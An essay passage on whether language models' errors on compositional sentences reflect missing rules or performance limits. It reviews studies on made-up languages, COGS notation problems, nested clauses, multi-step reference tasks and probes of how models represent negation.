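Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to meet the challenge through training. They used made-up languages in which some words stand for coloured circles and others for operations on them. If "dax" means a red circle and "dax blicket" means three red circles, then "fep blicket" should mean three of whatever "fep" means. In each round of training, they gave a small transformer examples from a new language, then a query containing a word that had appeared only in isolation in the examples. They then fixed the transformer's weights and tested it on queries about other new languages.

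Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and answered ten queries, and 80.7% of their answers matched the rules. Answers sampled from the network matched 82.4% of the time. For outputs longer than any in the examples, people matched the rules 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%. When the network gave its most probable answer each time, the best version got every answer right. The network also made mistakes that people make, such as turning each word into exactly one circle. This is only weak evidence that it works as people do, because Lake and Baroni had trained it to make such mistakes about as often as people did.

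Goodale and Mascarenhas then gave the best version 100 other queries with the same rules and examples. It always answered 51 of them correctly, however the words were matched to colours, and never answered 25 correctly. For one query of the form "x surround y after z thrice", the network had handled the form when the word it had seen only alone filled all three positions, but it gave the intended answer 46% of the time when x was a more familiar word. Its accuracy also depended on the colour of the new word, ranging from 62% for green to 16% for yellow. It could learn to repeat a circle two to eight times, the range in its training, but not one or nine times.

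Limited memory cannot explain the failure to repeat a circle once, because the network got longer outputs right. The effect of colour is hard to reconcile with a rule that applies to every colour alike. Some of the other errors are less serious, since about a quarter of the answers to that one query would be correct if "surround" applied last, to the result of everything after it. The language did not officially allow this grouping, but accepting it raises the network's score from 46% to 70%.

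People missed a fifth of the original queries, and Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new ones. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that people use shortcuts that depart from the symbolic ideal, and judges the gap between networks and people to be smaller than ever. But people would surely not do much worse on a query because the new circle was yellow. So this small network seems to have learned rules with gaps. It was not a language model. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention that GPT-4 scored 58% on the same task.

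### Errors caused by the notation

Another set of failures came from COGS, a 2020 test by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), 18 of the test's 21 categories put new words into familiar structures, and the other three use new structures. Models often did well with new words but scored close to zero with new structures, even in short sentences. A model trained on sentences like "Emma ate the cake on the table" could not translate "The cake on the table burned".

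In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) traced much of this failure to details of the formulas that don't affect meaning. COGS named each thing by the position of its word, so the cake was x_3 in the sentence about Emma and x_1 in the other. In training, nouns modified by a phrase like "on the table" never had a number that low. Any consistent numbering would express the same meaning, but COGS scoring required an exact match.

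Wu and colleagues trained two small networks from scratch, a transformer with about 4 million parameters and an LSTM, an older kind of network, with about 9 million. Moving some phrases to the front of their sentences and adding filler words like "um" changed the numbers without changing any meanings. This raised the transformer's score on sentences like "The cake on the table burned" from 0% to 20.5%. Adding examples such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" raised it to as much as 82.7%, but part of this larger gain came from teaching the network that subjects in English can have modifiers. Wu and colleagues observe that a learner who had seen modifiers only on objects might reasonably conclude that subjects cannot have them.

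Deeply nested clauses were another weak point. Deeper sentences are longer, so they needed numbers that had never occurred in training. Most of the failure disappeared when Wu and colleagues joined existing examples into longer ones without nesting anything more deeply. On modified subjects in their revised test, though, the transformer still averaged only 4.5% and the LSTM 13.4%. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) also reports persistent difficulty with new structures on SLOG, a later test with 17 more categories. SLOG's training sentences contain no relative clauses or questions, so a network that fails on those may not have had a chance to learn the rule. We can infer little from these results about large language models, which have been trained on many relative clauses.

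An answer key can also misstate a truth condition. Models scored much better after another team simplified the COGS formulas, but Wu and colleagues point out that the new formula for "A zebra needs to walk" means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk. If one zebra needs another to walk, but no zebra needs to walk, the formula is true and the sentence is false. A model that gave the right meaning would therefore lose marks.

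### Six explanations of one wrong answer

Linguists distinguish competence from performance to explain why people who know a language still make mistakes in it. Goodale and Mascarenhas suggest that someone might stumble over "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" because of an unpleasant experience with a man called Bill. The same kind of explanation could be given for any error by a model, so it needs independent support. If an obstacle is preventing a model from showing its competence, the model should perform better once the obstacle is removed.

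| Explanation of the error | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has no rule for the construction | It fails even on short sentences of that kind, and its answers depend on which words occur but not on their order |
| It has a rule but runs out of depth or memory | Accuracy falls as sentences get longer and recovers when the model can write down intermediate results |
| It lacks a fact | It also misjudges the simple sentence, and putting the fact in the prompt corrects both answers |
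| The readout is faulty | Its internal states separate true from false sentences better than its answers do |
| It gives the sentence another legitimate reading | Its answers fit that reading in every situation, and a clearer wording removes the disagreement |
| The answer key is wrong | Working out the truth condition afresh gives the model's answer |

More than one explanation can apply to the same test. For instance, a small Mistral model accepted "The hearts weren't red" when only some of the hearts were red. Nakshbandi and colleagues note that some adults also read the sentence this way, but that does not explain why other models rejected it.

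### How small errors add up

Suppose a model uses the right rule at every step but makes a mistake in applying it 2% of the time. If the mistakes are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the model will be right with probability 0.98ⁿ after n steps, which is 82% for ten steps and 67% for twenty. A model can therefore get a third of its twenty-step problems wrong even if it has all the right rules.

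True-or-false questions need a different calculation because two slips can cancel out. If each step is a "not" that the model misses 2% of the time, its accuracy after n steps is (1 + 0.96ⁿ)/2. That is 83% for ten steps and 72% for twenty, and it never falls below 50%. A model that scores near 50% on long sentences could be applying the rule with occasional slips, or it could be guessing. Testing it on shorter sentences would distinguish the two, since a model that applies the rule should do well on them.

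If a model applies a rule with occasional errors, its accuracy should decline smoothly as claims get longer. A collapse on one construction at any length suggests that a rule is missing, as when Lake and Baroni's network could not repeat a circle once. But the near-zero scores on COGS also looked like a collapse, and a numbering scheme was partly responsible. Researchers should therefore check that a failure persists in a different notation before concluding that a rule is missing.

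### Finding Amber's parent's friend

In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) varied the number of steps directly. Their Personal Relation Task describes six people, each with friends, enemies, parents or children among the others, and asks a question such as "Who is Amber's parent's friend?" The right answer is a person in one version of the task and a formula, friend(parent(amber)), in the other. Half the questions used ordinary names and words, and the other half replaced them with arbitrary letters.

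They tested GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and two 32-billion-parameter models. One of these was Qwen2.5, and the other was a version of it trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The scores below average all versions of the task:

| Model | Two relations | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
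| o3-mini | 94.4% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5 trained to reason | 91.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 92.2% | 82.5% | 79.4% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 88.4% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 68.8% |

No model's accuracy drops sharply as relations are added. Llama's score with two relations implies that it gets each relation right 94% of the time, which would give 73% with five relations, slightly above its actual 69%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5 gives 82%, and it scored 77%. Both models' accuracy falls a little faster than it would at a constant error rate, perhaps because longer phrases also make each step harder. The pattern still looks much more like a model applying a rule with some errors than a model that lacks the rule.

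Thirty-two people did the task with only two relations. They got 77% right overall, while the models averaged 93% at that length, but the two groups had different strengths. The next table gives the results by version. Some of its figures are calculated from averages that Evelo and colleagues report, and its scores for the models also include the longer phrases.

| Version | People (two relations) | Models (two to five relations) |
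|---|---|---|
| Name the person, ordinary words | 84% | about 94% |
| Write the formula, ordinary words | 89% | about 97% |
| Name the person, letters | 81% | 66% |
| Write the formula, letters | 53% | about 93% |

Evelo and colleagues take this contrast to support Bender and Koller's view that models lack grounding in the world. A simpler explanation is that the versions require different numbers of steps. A model can write the formula in ordinary words by rearranging the question, without looking anyone up. To name a person with letters, it seems to need extra lookups between letters and people as well as the steps from one person to the next. Training Qwen2.5 to reason also narrowed the gap between formulas and people, although it gave the model no contact with anything outside text.

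Naming the person is a better test for truth conditions than writing a formula. A formula shows that the model has grouped the words correctly, but whether "Amber's parent's friend is a pilot" is true depends on who that friend is.

### Nested clauses and human limits

People also lose track of complicated sentences. In "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", the boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat and the cat meowed. Many readers miss this at first. George Miller and Noam Chomsky argued in 1963 that the difficulty comes from people's limited memory, not from a gap in their knowledge of grammar. People who easily understand a sentence with one nested clause can usually work out one with two if they have time, pencil and paper.

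Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked models 9,720 questions about such sentences, with one to six nested clauses. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose sizes are undisclosed, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. With reasoning off, accuracy fell steadily from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six. Half of the sentences described implausible events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Implausibility made little difference with one or two nested clauses, but with six, accuracy was on average more than nine percentage points lower on implausible sentences than on plausible ones.

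The steady decline suggests that the models tracked structure less reliably as depth increased, and the growing effect of plausibility suggests that they then relied on what usually happens. But the answer key probably understates their ability. A third of the questions were about causes and consequences. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the key gives the mailman startling the dog as the cause of the bark. The sentence would also be true if the dog barked at a squirrel an hour later, so a model that read it literally and declined to name a cause would lose marks.

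Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 volunteers on sentences with up to four nested clauses. Plausibility helped people at some nesting depths and hindered them at others. The test had only three people per sentence, too few to show that people differ from models.

Millière and Buckner note that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and that Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found the same tendency in language models in 2024. They also cite evidence that models can form a general circuit for simple logical arguments, which stored knowledge about the world then overrides. A wrong answer would then reflect interference with a competence the model has. But a believable conclusion can mislead a system with no logical rule in the same way, so human-like errors do not establish competence without further evidence, such as a circuit of this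 kind.

These studies of nesting and family relations tested models from 2025 or earlier, which have since been replaced by much stronger ones. A later model, Claude Opus 4.7, did well on Hasan and colleagues' plainly worded questions about probability, but those questions were short. The depths at which the older models failed are a poor guide to where current frontier models would start to fail.

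### Do written steps count?

When Madhusudan and colleagues turned on the models' reasoning modes, accuracy improved, although some of the written reasoning still described a plausible event instead of the one in the sentence. Whether this improvement shows competence depends on whether the claim is about the model with written reasoning or without it. We say that people can multiply seven-digit numbers if they can do it on paper, even though few can do it in their heads. By the same standard, a model can interpret a complex sentence if it can do so in writing. The narrower claim that it computes the truth condition before producing its first word would have to be tested without written reasoning.

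Working on paper helps people because they use what they write at one step in the next. Millière and Buckner warn that this may not hold for models. They cite findings that the validity of a model's written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether its answer is right, and that training on nonsensical steps can even improve performance. But they also note that writing lets a model solve problems that must be worked through in sequence and that it could not solve in a single pass.

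Researchers can test whether a trace affects a model's answer by editing the trace. Suppose a model asked to name the friend of Amber's parent writes that Amber's parent is Chris. If someone changes "Chris" to "Dana" and the model then names Dana's friend, the written step is part of how it reaches its answer and should count towards the competence of the model with its notes. If the model still names Chris's friend, it probably computed the answer elsewhere, and the trace is poor evidence of how it did so.

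### When the answer ignores what the model represents

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with answers in six open-weight models, each before and after post-training. One test used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which is true because Bokaro is in India. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every version of every model. The table shows how well the models' preference for "True" over "False" did so, with Laubrock's scores converted to AUROC, on which guessing gives 0.5:

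| Model | Before post-training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The early Gemma figures are less reliable because those versions rarely answered "True" or "False". Apertus scored below 0.5 before post-training, which means it leaned more towards "True" for false statements than for true ones, as if "not" were missing. Post-training corrected the answers wherever they had been wrong.

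Post-training made much less difference on affirmative statements about a wide range of facts. OLMo 2's answers scored 0.90 both before and after it, and the probe scored only 0.94 before it. The main limit here seems to have been the model's knowledge, since its answers left little information unused.

Laubrock concludes that the models combined each fact with the negation but that several did not use the result. The probes do not quite establish this, because every statement in the set was negated. A probe could succeed by detecting whether the city belongs with the country and reversing the label, without detecting the effect of "not". In the early versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on affirmative statements got the negated ones mostly backwards, with AUROCs of 0.18 and 0.16. Those models may have represented Bokaro's location correctly but not applied "not", in which case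 the error would come from a missing rule rather than a faulty readout. Training one probe on a mixture of affirmative and negated statements would help distinguish these explanations.

Laubrock also copied internal states from the fine-tuned versions into the original ones to see which states produced the improvement. From about the middle of the network onward, it came mostly from the states after the statement, where the model computes its answer. The models differed in earlier layers. Copying only the states for the statement's own words produced 82% of the improvement in OLMo 2 at layer 12, but never more than 23% in Apertus. So in OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed how the model represents a negated statement as well as how it answers.

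The training data may explain why the answers improved. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false. Laubrock found none that asked whether a person or an AI had written a text. Post-training made the six models' answers to that question less accurate on average. A model's answers can therefore depend on how much it has practised a particular kind of question, so they are an uneven guide to what it represents.

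### Correcting the state

Millière and Buckner suggest testing for misrepresentation by correcting a wrong internal state and seeing whether the answer changes. This test can also help to distinguish a faulty readout from an earlier mistake. If the state was already right, the fault is in the readout. If the state was wrong but correcting it changes nothing, the answer did not depend on that state.

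Researchers can run the test on each part of a complex claim. For example, a model might wrongly reject "not every pilot is a swimmer" in a situation where one pilot cannot swim. If its state for "every pilot is a swimmer" is already wrong, the error is in the inner clause, perhaps because the model misread who can swim. If that state is right but the state for the whole sentence is wrong, the step for "not" has failed. If both are right, the error is in the readout. In each case, correcting the suspect state should correct the answer.

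Laubrock ran part of this test by pushing the internal states of OLMo 2 and Apertus along a truth direction just before they answered. In the original models, this changed the answers no more than pushing along comparison directions did, so their answers seem not to have depended on the information that the probes found. After fine-tuning, the answers changed as predicted. Because the push came so late, it could not show whether the models had combined "not" with the rest of the sentence at an earlier step.

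### One error, three standards

A model might answer "false" to "The city of Bokaro is not in China". On a causal theory of reference, "Bokaro" names the Indian city if the model's use of the word descends from people's use of it. The sentence is then true and the model is wrong about it, just as a person can refer to Peano and still be wrong about him. The mistake is slight evidence against the claim that the model's judgments track truth conditions, but it is not evidence against reference.

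An inferentialist would want more of the model's answers before deciding what the error shows. If the model also accepts that Bokaro is in India and that no Indian city is in China, it is committed to the sentence it rejected. If it withdraws its answer once someone points this out, it probably made a slip in using a word it has mastered. But if it keeps rejecting true negated sentences on every topic, whatever else it has accepted, then "not" does not have its usual inferential role for the model, and the error would count against the sentence having its usual meaning for the model.

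On a mechanistic standard, researchers would look inside the model for a state that marks "Bokaro is in China" as false, and then for a step that reverses it because of "not". The word's history and the model's other answers would not settle the matter. If both the state and the step exist but the final answer does not reflect them, the model computed the right result and still gave the wrong answer. If no such step exists, the model did not compose the meaning of this sentence, and answering "true" would not have changed that.
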